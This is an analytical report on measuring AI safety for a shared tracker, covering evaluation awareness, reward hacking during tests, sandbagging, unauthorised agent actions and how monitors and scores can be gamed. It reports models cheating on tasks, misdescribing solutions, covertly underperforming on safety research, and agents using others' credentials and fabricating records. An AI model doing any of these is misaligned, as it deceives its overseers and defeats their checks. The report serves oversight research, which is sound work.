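Time limits can have a similar effect. For the software security company Endor Labs, Compagna (2026) tested Fable 5 on 200 security problems and recorded more timeouts and cheating than for any earlier model. Fable 5 also solved four problems that no model had solved before. Its middling score of 59.8 per cent for working solutions is therefore a poor summary of what it can do.

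| Case | Likely effect on the score | Deliberate? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the best of many private variants | Too high | Yes, and LMArena allowed it |
| Entering a special version of Llama 4 | Too high | Yes, though Meta disclosed it |
| Test problems in the training data | Too high | Probably not |
| Tests that reject correct solutions | Too low | No |
| Safeguards that pass questions to an older model | Too low for the underlying model | The safeguard was deliberate, but its effect on the tests probably wasn't |

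A developer's intent matters when deciding whether to blame the company, but it matters much less to someone choosing a model, because a distorted score misleads them by the same number of points whether or not the distortion was deliberate.

### How far this applies to safety scores

A developer can repeat any noisy test in private and report only the best result. This is probably easier with safety tests than it was on Chatbot Arena, because developers run many safety tests themselves and no website operator counts the attempts. Contamination is also possible wherever the questions are public. But a model that has memorised 1,000 harmful requests will at least refuse them, which is useful in a way that memorising the answers to old programming problems is not.

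Developers have less reason to inflate their safety scores than their Chatbot Arena rankings, at least until a law or a large contract depends on the safety scores. A high ranking could attract users and investors, while few customers choose a chatbot for its refusal rate. Developers even have a reason to want low scores on some tests. If a model scores highly on a test of whether it can help make biological weapons, its developer may have to pay for expensive safeguards or delay the release. A developer can get a low score by not trying very hard to find out what the model can do.

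There is little direct evidence that developers selectively report their best safety results. They may seldom do it, or outsiders may be unable to see the results they leave out. The silent changes to safety frameworks show that companies sometimes omit unflattering information, but leaving a weakened promise out of a list of changes doesn't show that they also hide bad test results. The capability rankings are good evidence that selective reporting can happen in this industry, but they don't establish how often it affects safety scores. Some safety scores also rise with a model's general ability, so distortions in capability tests may affect them directly.

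### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 programming tasks to measure its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the model broke rules or exploited loopholes more often than any public model METR had evaluated.

METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, slightly less than that of Claude Opus 4.6. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Leaving them out gave about 71 hours but removed much of the data from the most informative tasks, so that estimate was extremely uncertain. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

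An invented example shows how the same runs can produce such different answers. Suppose a model attempts 16-hour tasks 20 times. It succeeds honestly in eight runs, fails honestly in two and cheats in ten. If we simplify METR's formula by setting k to 1, the time horizon is

h = 16 × p / (1 − p)

where p is the success rate.

| How the tester counts cheating | Success rate in the example | Time horizon in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
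|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 8 of 20 (40%) | 11 hours | 11.3 hours |
| Not at all | 8 of 10 (80%) | 64 hours | About 71 hours |
| As success | 18 of 20 (90%) | 144 hours | Over 270 hours |

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants to give the model work, because a task the model cheated on still needs doing. But it probably understates the model's ability, since the model might have completed the task without cheating. Counting cheating as success overstates that ability, because a loophole in a test won't help with a real project without one. The highest estimate also far exceeds the length of METR's longest tasks, which take a person about a day.

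The choice can also distort the trend. Suppose the developer in the example trained the model to stop cheating, without making it better at programming, and the model then succeeded honestly in 80 per cent of its runs. Under METR's usual rule, its time horizon would rise from 11 to 64 hours. A reader of the chart would see alarming progress in capability, although the model had only stopped cheating. A tracker that publishes a time horizon should therefore also publish the share of runs in which the model cheated.

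### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested, can also distort results. In an early study, the MATS training programme and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, gave nine models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On transcripts of agents at work it scored 0.95, close to the human score of 0.996. The models also tended to mistake real use for tests.

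Models have since become better at recognising tests, or at least they show it more often. Snorkel AI's *Adapting Senior SWE-Bench for more benchmark-aware models* (2026) reports that fewer than 1 per cent of runs on its programming benchmark at first showed signs of reward hacking. Snorkel AI tightened the benchmark after seeing that Claude Fable 5 was much more aware of its situation. OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Chinese models show this awareness too. In *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Constantin (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 60 per cent for evaluation awareness in a study by Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory.

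Anthropic gives a different figure for Claude Mythos 5.2. It uses tools that read the model's internal activity during simulated tasks, and a judge decides whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge saw this in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5. Neo Research and Anthropic measured different things, so their figures don't establish that Kimi is more aware of tests than Mythos.

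cheema's complaint is that Anthropic barely estimates whether this awareness made Mythos behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, the 43 per cent is very hard to use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of test transcripts, and awareness influences its choices in 43 per cent. If awareness caused all the misbehaviour, the rate without it would be zero. If awareness instead prevented misbehaviour in every transcript that it influenced, the rate without it would be 45 per cent. Both extremes are implausible, but the two published numbers can't rule out either.

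Written reasoning is no better a guarantee, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that its models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect.

### Worse in the test than at work

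*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study of six of the company's models published on 3 November, found that the models behaved worse during testing than afterwards, the opposite of what people usually fear. The study examined whether agents respect warnings and restrictions that they come across during long tasks. For example, an agent told to tidy up a set of files might find a note asking people not to delete one of them.

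Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a safety test with how they behaved in similar situations from real use. The news site Infobae reports that the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

| | In the test | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs in which a model wrote that it was in a test | 57.0–83.7% | 4.6–23.5% |

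The models' performance seemed to depend on what they were told about the test's purpose, not on whether they recognised the test. They did substantially better when Hsu and Arnesen named the correct purpose and substantially worse when given a wrong one. Simply telling the models that they were in an evaluation did not change the results significantly.

The models' own guesses fitted this pattern. Models succeeded in 61.3 per cent of runs in which they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8 per cent of runs in which they thought it was about resisting prompt injection. The success rate over all runs was 46.1 per cent. If a model suspects that a tester has planted hostile instructions, a note telling it not to delete a file looks like something it should ignore.

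Wrong guesses can make a large difference to a score. Suppose a model always guesses one of those two purposes, and succeeds at the rates that OpenAI found. If it guesses correctly 60 per cent of the time, its score will be 46 per cent. If a new version guesses correctly only 30 per cent of the time, its score will fall to 34 per cent:

(0.3 × 61.3) + (0.7 × 22.8) ≈ 34

A tracker would report that the new version respects warnings less, although it might be just as careful whenever it understood the situation.

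The experiment in which the researchers named a purpose is stronger evidence than the models' guesses, because a model may guess wrongly in cases that are harder for other reasons. Results improved when the researchers named the correct purpose, but this is unsurprising because naming it comes close to telling the model the right answer. The fall in results when they named a wrong purpose is more informative.

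Neither result proves that wrong guesses explain the whole gap between the test and real use. Hsu and Arnesen could only roughly match the test cases to real ones, so the test cases may have been harder. They also studied only six models, all from OpenAI, and one kind of safety test, so it would be rash to conclude that models in general are safer in real use than in tests.

In the study, models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use. Trackers could therefore still use the test to compare models, even though its scores did not match the levels seen in real use. Comparisons between different developers' models may be less reliable, because those models may infer different purposes for the same test.

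The paper also reports that models sometimes mistake real work for a test, in up to nearly a quarter of real cases. A model that thinks nothing is at stake might be careless with someone's real files. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave as if the consequences may be real, even when it suspects a test.

### Better when told about the test

A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 points the other way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models in an environment that tempts them to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

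| Model | Cheating rate without the sentence | Cheating rate with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheats about three-fifths as often as Fable 5.1 when the sentence is absent, and about an eighth as often when it is present. The 34 per cent figure might be too low, because the temptation to cheat was fairly obvious and Fable 5.2 may have recognised the test in some runs even without the sentence.

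On peralice's wider benchmark, which is still in development, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30 per cent. But Fable 5.2 also misdescribed some of its solutions and exploited a weakness in a separate task that nobody had designed as a trap. peralice tentatively concludes that the two models lie and exploit weak scoring to a similar extent, and that Fable 5.2 is better mainly at avoiding recognisable traps. Gray Swan's tracker gives both models the same reward hacking rate, which is compatible with their being similar.

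This is much weaker evidence than OpenAI's study. peralice did the work in a couple of days, tested the added sentence in only one environment, and later withdrew the original title, which had described Fable 5.2 as very paranoid. The fall from 34 to 7 per cent is large enough to deserve a proper replication, but it is too weak a basis for correcting Fable 5.2's scores on other tests.

### Why the bias can run either way

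The two findings are compatible because a model that recognises a test may try to do what it thinks the tester wants. If it correctly guesses that the test is about cheating, it will cheat less and look more honest than it is in real use. If it mistakes a test of caution for a test of something else, it may look more reckless than it is in real use. Fable 5.2 changed its behaviour after only a hint that it was being measured, while OpenAI's models did not respond significantly to such a hint and needed to know what the test was for.

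Some models may also have learned to treat graded tasks as a game. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on its worst training tasks, many of which rewarded cheating. This model was no worse than an ordinary one when users made harmful requests in normal conversation, but it behaved much worse when it could see that someone would grade its answer. Since Anthropic set out to create a bad model, the experiment shows only that poor training can make a model misbehave specifically in tests.

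Models might also sandbag, or deliberately do worse than they can. This would be especially dangerous in tests of biological or cyber capabilities, where a weak result suggests that a model needs fewer safeguards. In his review of GPT-6.2 Astra, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that one outside evaluator found large improvements in its biological abilities while others found mixed or weak results, and his best explanation is sandbagging. That is possible, but different evaluators use different tests, and a model can easily improve on one and not on another.

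There is better evidence that an OpenAI model underperforms on certain work without disclosing it, although the reason is unclear. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* cites an OpenAI experiment with matched programming tasks. GPT-6 Astra met about 10 per cent of the hidden marking criteria when OpenAI described the tasks as safety research, and about 16 per cent when it described them as capabilities research. In most of the sessions where OpenAI's researchers had first noticed the problem, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly.

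Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that Astra was being strategic. He thought it more likely that the model found the safety tasks suspicious but did not want to refuse openly. The measurement problem is much the same either way, because a tester who described the task differently would have got a score about 60 per cent higher.

No standard correction can fix these distortions. Adding 20 points to every safety score would be roughly right for some of OpenAI's models on the warnings test but badly wrong for Fable 5.2 on peralice's test. A tester has to measure the bias for each model on each test, and measure it again when either changes.

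### OpenAI's combination of evidence

OpenAI responded to these problems in December 2026 with *How we measure alignment*, which describes how the company combines fixed tests, observation of models in use, and audits in which AI agents search for bad behaviour. OpenAI accepts that none of these methods is enough on its own.

Fixed tests make it easy to compare models and to notice if an old problem returns. Their main weakness is that models become better at noticing inconsistencies and artificial obstacles, so newer models may recognise a test that seemed realistic to earlier ones. OpenAI says it has to keep making the tests more realistic and checking whether they still predict real behaviour. It has also reported that improvements on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use, but it strengthened other safeguards at around the same time, so it is hard to know how much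 the tests contributed.

Observing models in real use avoids many of the artificial clues found in tests, but serious failures may be rare. OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, as reported by Transformer, suggest that the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one in 400 real programming tasks. If another model did so in one in 500, researchers would need roughly 140,000 tasks from each model to detect the difference reliably. Users also give different models different work, monitors miss some misbehaviour, and safeguards that block an action prevent researchers from seeing what would have happened next.

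To make comparisons fairer, OpenAI has new models continue earlier conversations, with users' identities removed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, found that models suspected they were being tested about as often in these simulations as in real use. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the new rate better than the previous model's rate did in 8 of 11 cases, and better than deliberately difficult prompts did in all four cases. These results are promising but based on very few cases. Tossing a coin would give at least 8 successes out of 11 about one time in nine. OpenAI also admits that it has to simulate the responses of tools that agents use, and that inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the situation is artificial.

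The auditing agents have a lot of computing power and can keep changing a task until a model misbehaves. OpenAI says these agents have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost ones. Such audits are good for finding failures that nobody thought to test for. But because they search for the worst behaviour, they reveal little about how often it happens. A more persistent auditor will also find more failures in the same model, so a tracker could not fairly compare two developers by counting what their auditors found.

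Combining the methods is sensible because they have different weaknesses. If a model respects warnings in fixed tests, in real use and under pressure from an auditor, the same mistake is unlikely to explain all three results. But OpenAI controls all three methods and decides what to publish. OpenAI's alignment researchers acknowledge that outside evaluators generally can't see evidence from real use, because the conversations are private. A public tracker therefore usually has only test results, the evidence most exposed to evaluation awareness. Without releasing any conversations, developers could publish how far the result of each major safety test differs from the model's behaviour in comparable real use.

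## Choosing and combining indicators for a shared tracker

Developers' internal records contain the best evidence about how AI agents behave at work. A shared tracker could ask every frontier developer to publish the same few figures from those records, alongside test results from outsiders. Its designers would have to pick those figures from hundreds of candidates, define them precisely enough that two companies count the same events in the same way, and decide whether to combine them into a grade.

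### Start with a decision

An indicator is worth including in a tracker if some plausible value of it would change what somebody does. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to let its AI agents change its product code without a person approving each change. Its safety staff, and perhaps a regulator, will want to know how often agents already take unauthorized actions. A rate of one task in a million might justify relaxing the rules, while one in a hundred would not. The number of safety researchers at the company would hardly affect this decision.

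In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest that governments tie their plans to observable triggers. For example, if AI systems automate more than half of AI research, anyone who had assumed slow progress should reconsider. They prefer several imperfect signals to one definitive metric, and they think annual assessments would be too slow if powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s.

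### One indicator, fully specified

The example specification below is for unauthorised actions by AI agents per 10,000 internal tasks. Others might reasonably set some of its boundaries differently.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to widen, keep or reduce what agents may do without approval |
| Unit | One task, meaning everything an agent does between a person's instruction and the end of the job, including work it hands to other agents |
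| Numerator | Monitored tasks in which an agent attempted at least one action that the company's written permissions did not allow, whether or not it succeeded |
| Denominator | All monitored internal tasks, except deliberate tests |
| Severity 1 | No plausible harm, such as opening a file outside the assigned folder |
| Severity 2 | A reversible change, or use of a password the agent was not given |
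| Severity 3 | Hiding an action, switching off monitoring or damaging work |
| Severity 4 | Reaching outside the company's systems, or harm that nobody can easily reverse |
| Source | Agents' logs, which an automated monitor searches and people then check |
| Frequency | Monthly, with severity 4 incidents reported within days |
| Uncertainty | A 95 per cent interval, and the share of planted violations that the monitor caught |
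| Companion | Share of tasks monitored, at each level of permission |

The published rate, given separately for each severity level, is

rate = 10,000 × (tasks with an unauthorised action / tasks monitored)

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest existing proposal, which is for companies to count incidents in which AI systems try to subvert research, for example by sabotaging an experiment. The paper acknowledges that subversion is hard to tell apart from a misunderstood instruction. Comparing each action with a written permission avoids guessing at an agent's intentions, but the count then includes honest mistakes, which is one reason to separate the severity levels.

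OpenAI has already published roughly the kind of data a shared tracker would need. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that in five months the company monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, and none triggered the most severe kind. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, that is about 0.5 moderate alerts per 10,000 runs. But many of the alerts came from deliberate tests, and it is unclear whether a "conversation" is the same as a run, so readers can't compare this rate with another company's.

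OpenAI also says that its monitor caught everything employees had reported separately. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison can't reveal violations that both the employees and the monitor missed.

Random checks won't easily find the violations a monitor misses, because they are so rare. Suppose a company monitors 200,000 tasks and finds 12 violations, a rate of 0.6 per 10,000 with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.0. If its staff then read 10,000 unflagged tasks and find nothing, the rate of missed violations could still be as high as 3 per 10,000, five times the published figure. Planting violations to test the monitor is more efficient. If it catches 40 out of 50, the true rate is probably nearer 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 per 10,000, provided real violations are as easy to catch as planted ones.

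### Ways to distort it

The most obvious way to game an indicator is to stop monitoring where the problems occur. Suppose a company's agents commit 45 violations in 900,000 routine tasks and 150 violations in 100,000 tasks with access to sensitive systems.

| | All tasks monitored | Sensitive tasks left out |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per 10,000 monitored tasks | 1.95 | 0.5 |
| Share of all tasks monitored | 100% | 90% |
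| Share of sensitive tasks monitored | 100% | 0% |

The published rate falls by about three-quarters, although the agents behave as before. Monitoring 90 per cent of tasks sounds adequate, so readers can detect the manipulation from the companion indicator only if the company reports it separately for sensitive tasks. Other distortions require different companion indicators.

| What the company does | What would expose it |
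|---|---|
| Splits each job into several small tasks | Violations per 1,000 hours of agents' work |
| Permits agents to do almost anything | A published list of permissions |
| Makes the monitor less sensitive | Share of planted violations caught |
| Labels real incidents as tests, or as minor | The number of tests, and an outsider's grading of a sample |

An honest company can also look worse after improving its monitor. If a new monitor catches 90 per cent of violations instead of 45, the reported rate doubles even if the true rate stays the same. Readers need to know the share of violations the monitor catches to interpret a rise as well as a fall.

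### Metrics for the automation of AI research

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, which makes theirs the fullest plan for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people can still supervise it. Their main concern is the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. They rate each metric for feasibility and for how sensitive the information is.

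| Metric | Who could collect it | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test scores on AI research tasks | Companies, outside testers | High | Low |
| 2. Experiments comparing AI, people and mixed teams | Companies, outside researchers | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| 3. Share of planted sabotage that oversight catches | Companies | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| 4. Tests for misbehaviour such as reward hacking | Companies, outside testers | High | Low to moderate |
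| 5. Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given result | Companies, and outsiders in part | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| 6. Researchers' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Companies, using outsiders' surveys | High | Low |
| 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Companies, using outsiders' surveys | Low to moderate | High |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | Companies, using outsiders' software | Moderate | Low to moderate |
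| 9. Defects in AI's work, by level of human review | Companies | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 10. Attempts by AI to subvert research | Companies | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Companies, and outsiders in part | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| 12. How companies divide computing power between activities | Companies, and outsiders in part | Moderate to high | High |
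| 13. Computing costs as a share of research spending | Companies | High | Moderate |
| 14. What AI may do without approval | Companies | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

The four most feasible metrics are two kinds of test, a staff survey and an accounting ratio. None of them directly shows whether people catch AI's mistakes. Metrics 3, 9 and 10 come closest, but all three have low to moderate feasibility, mostly because companies would have to build new systems to detect or track the problems. Readers of a tracker that started with the easiest metrics would therefore learn a lot about automation but little about oversight. Permission lists are a good compromise, since companies already have to decide what their agents may do. Chan and colleagues also list metric 7 among the most feasible starting points for tracking oversight, which seems inconsistent with their own rating of it.

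Most of the metrics are ambiguous by themselves. Suppose a company spends $700 million of its $1 billion research budget on computing, then adds $200 million to the budget for a larger training run. Computing's share of the spending, which is metric 13, rises from 70 to 75 per cent without any automation. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work increase, that is more worrying than either change alone.

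They also warn that a small change in a metric could accompany a large change in pace. If AI does a share *a* of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research becomes 1 / (1 − a) times as fast. Going from 95 to 99 per cent automation would raise the speed-up from 20 times to 100. Shortages of computing power would probably prevent speed-ups that large, but the same logic applies to smaller bottlenecks. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. A tracker should track human review closely, because removing it would both speed up research and reduce oversight.

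Most of this evidence has to come from the companies, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes what they release as patchy and voluntary. Sarma and colleagues see a collective action problem, since a company that reports alone may attract regulators' attention and help its competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive metrics in confidence and perhaps publish industry totals. Confidential collection is probably the quickest way to get the data, but industry totals put no pressure on any particular company. For unauthorised actions, companies could publish their rates and coverage under their own names and give only regulators the details that might help an attacker.

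### Faults in existing safety benchmarks

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 existing benchmarks and found the same faults repeatedly. Designers will be tempted to fill the rest of the tracker with such benchmarks.

| Finding | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Test only for risks that the designers already knew about | 170 (81%) |
| Rely mainly or only on a pass-or-fail rate | 166 (79%) |
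| Use a fixed set of test data | 186 (89%) |
| Test single exchanges instead of longer interactions | 143 (68%) |
| Distinguish levels of severity | 36 (17%) |
| Give a principled reason for those levels | 14 (7%) |

The pass rates matter most for a tracker, because readers easily mistake them for the probability of harm. Suppose two chatbots each comply with 2 per cent of harmful requests. If one in 1,000 requests to the first is harmful, and one in 10,000 to the second, the first will give 20 harmful answers per million requests and the second will give 2. Yu and colleagues recommend combining benchmark results with estimates of real use in this way. Even a rough estimate would help, though companies would have to disclose how often people make harmful requests.

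Their call for benchmarks that reveal unforeseen risks is harder to meet in a tracker. An open-ended search looks for something different each time, so its results can't be compared across years. A tracker could describe such discoveries in words and add an indicator once testers know what to count.

Benchmarks can use the same name for different measures. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks and found that a "safety score" might measure whether a model keeps a secret in one and whether it follows medical ethics in another. It also found that 137 of the benchmarks had stale code repositories, so the people running a tracker should be ready to maintain any benchmark they adopt.

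Before adopting any indicator, designers should work out what a useless model would score. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, did this for R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Its headline metric is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, so a model that always answers "unsafe" scores

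F1 = (2 × 0.527) / (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69

This beats five of the 21 real models, all of which can at least partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. Averaging the accuracy on safe and unsafe records would give the useless model only 0.5.

A joint score prevents a similar trick. Solanke describes a benchmark called NESSiE, which gives credit only if a model both withholds forbidden information and provides permitted information in a matching case, so a model that always refuses gets zero. The joint score also shows how often a model succeeds at both halves, which can't be worked out from separate averages. A model that succeeds at each half 80 per cent of the time could succeed at both anywhere from 60 to 80 per cent of the time.

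### Safety scores that follow capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether safety benchmarks measure anything that ordinary capability tests don't. The title is their term for presenting capability improvements as safety improvements.

For their test, they first collected the scores of dozens of models on capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They then gave each model a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the pattern that explains most of the differences between models. That score captured about 71 per cent of the variation among chat models. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, which is 1 if the models fall in the same order on both and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

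MT-Bench, which people then used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 0.787 with capability, higher than the average of 0.675 between two capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 0.4 as low. Including MT-Bench in a tracker that already shows capability would add little information, and a developer could raise its safety score just by training a larger model.

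A benchmark can correlate strongly with capability and still be valid. More capable models may really make fewer dangerous mistakes, and a test of whether a model can help build a weapon should follow capability. Random numbers would have a correlation near zero, so a low correlation isn't enough to make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues point out.

The test also needs many models. Wang, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between general knowledge and one of R-Judge's measures across their first nine models, but 0.16 across 20. A trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared across 18. A tracker that covers nine companies can't run this test reliably on their flagship models alone, so it should include older and smaller ones.

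A model can also score better on safety because it is less capable. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came first of 18 on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It came last at recognising harmless records in R-Judge and second to last at resisting hostile instructions. AgentHarm's score doesn't distinguish between refusing a task and failing at it, so the model may have come first partly because it couldn't complete the tasks.

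*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) uses a more direct check. It compares safe models with the same models with their safeguards removed, and small models with larger ones. A useful safety measure should respond strongly to the removal of safeguards and weakly to size. Scenario realism, one of the measures it examined, responded strongly to size and not at all to the removal of safeguards. The check is crude, because a measure that detects removed safeguards may still miss subtler faults, but a measure that fails it should not be included in a safety tracker.

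However, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that safety progress and capability progress are only partly correlated, and that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability much more than greater capability would predict.

### The arithmetic of a composite score

Suppose a tracker scores companies from 0 to 100 on resistance to misuse and on control of their own agents. Company A scores 90 and 30, and company B scores 55 on both. The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product.

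| Method | A (90, 30) | B (55, 55) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 60 | 55 | A |
| Geometric mean | 52 | 55 | B |
| Minimum | 30 | 55 | B |

The ordinary mean lets excellent protection against misuse make up for poor control of agents. The geometric mean allows this only partly, and the minimum doesn't allow it at all. The choice also affects which score A will try to raise next. Under the ordinary mean, A gains 5 points by raising either score by 10. Under the geometric mean, it gains about 8 points by raising its weak score to 40 but only about 3 by raising its strong one to 100. Under the minimum, it gains only by raising its weak score.

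If a failure in either domain could cause a catastrophe, the geometric mean or the minimum makes more sense than the arithmetic mean, because good protection against misuse won't stop an out-of-control agent. But the minimum depends entirely on one score, which may be the noisiest. The geometric mean is oversensitive near zero, where raising a score from 1 to 2 has the same proportional effect as raising it from 45 to 90.

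Weights can reverse a ranking too. A beats B if misuse gets more than about 42 per cent of the weight under the ordinary mean, or more than 55 per cent under the geometric mean. A tracker could publish the range of weights over which each company keeps its place.

A company can gain by withholding a bad score if the tracker averages only the scores it has. Suppose a company scores 80 out of 100 in one domain and knows it would score 20 in the other. Its average is 50 if it discloses both scores and 80 if it withholds the second. Counting the missing score as zero would lower its average to 40 and remove the incentive to withhold, but would be unfair to a company the tracker had not yet tested in that domain. The tracker could instead show the possible range, 40 to 90, and rank a company by the low end only if it has refused to disclose its score.

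The same approach works for tests that produce invalid answers. In Wang, Han and colleagues' study, the share of valid answers on one benchmark ranged from 38.7 to 100 per cent. If a model gave valid answers 38.7 per cent of the time and was safe in 80 per cent of those, its true safety rate could be between 31 and 92 per cent.

### A dashboard with adjustable scores

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, September 2026) presents a tracker that lets readers change how its results are combined. The tracker is not an official EU product, but it covers the four main risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It tests 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. The pipeline rewrites each item in four ways and also places it in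 a simulated workplace, so that models can't rely on having memorised the original.

Readers can choose between the average over these versions and the worst case, which uses each item's lowest score. The worst case lowers the models' scores by between 15 and 37 points. Three models that nearly tie on average look very different:

| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 |
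| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 49.3 |

Scoring a model by its worst answer across several rewrites of a request is useful to anyone worried about attackers who keep rephrasing. But some of the fall from the average score is inevitable, because the worst of several answers will usually score below their average. Worst-case scoring also gives faulty rewrites more influence. A human judge found that 83 per cent of a sample of rewrites kept the original harm, but only half of the reworded manipulation items did.

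A second control takes account of capability, on the reasoning that a more capable model could do more damage. If s is the safety score, c is the model's score on a capability index and w is the weight that the reader chooses, then

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

A capable model with s = 80 and c = 50 beats a weaker one with s = 60 and c = 20 by 80 to 60 when w = 0, but loses by 63 to 69 when w = 0.5. Both results are reasonable. The first score describes how a model behaves, and the second is closer to how much harm it might do.

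The dashboard also gives letter grades, in 15 bands from F- to A+. Meta's 33.9 earns a D+ and DeepSeek's 31.6 a D, but Google's 50.9 and Alibaba's 48.3 both earn a C, even though the gap between them is slightly larger. Letter grades are easy to understand, but they exaggerate some small differences and hide others. Yu and colleagues similarly criticize severity scales, which often use letters or numbers without explaining whether the steps between them are equal.

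Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to explore the dashboard. Twenty said they understood what the score meant, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. The sample is small, and people may overestimate their own understanding, so the problem could be worse. Adjustable controls also let each company advertise its score under the setting that suits it best. Operators of a tracker with such controls should fix the default setting before they see the results and require anyone quoting a score from another setting to name that setting.

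### A single grade or a profile

A single grade is much easier to use, because people can remember it and newspapers can print it. The Wisconsin hospital reports also suggest that publication works partly because it makes the worst performers obvious. If a tracker doesn't rank companies, someone else probably will, as newspapers did with Welsh and English schools, and they may choose a worse formula.

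But a single grade gives a company an incentive to improve whatever is easiest, and it can combine measures that should be kept separate. xAI got an F in the AI Safety Index, which mostly rates company practices, but came third of nine on Emmerson and colleagues' dashboard, which tests models. Averaging the two would produce a mediocre grade and hide the useful finding that xAI's models do better in these tests than its policies would suggest.

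A profile of separate indicators keeps information that a combined score loses. It is also harder to game, because an improvement in one column can't hide a decline in another. But few people will read 37 columns, and a company can quote only its best result.

A short profile with the weakest result at the top seems better. Each company would get about five domain scores, and the headline would name the lowest, as in "Company A: 30 for control of agents". A journalist could understand this in seconds, and Company A couldn't improve its headline by improving its protection against misuse. To avoid shaming a company for bad luck, the tracker should call a domain weak only if the score's whole margin of error lies below a published threshold. The scores would have to measure comparable things, so the profile should leave out pace.

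### When to set a target

A target makes sense when the easiest way to reach it is to do what people want. It also needs a stable definition, a companion indicator that would reveal likely distortions, and some evidence that reaching the target makes a difference. Few AI safety indicators meet all these conditions yet.

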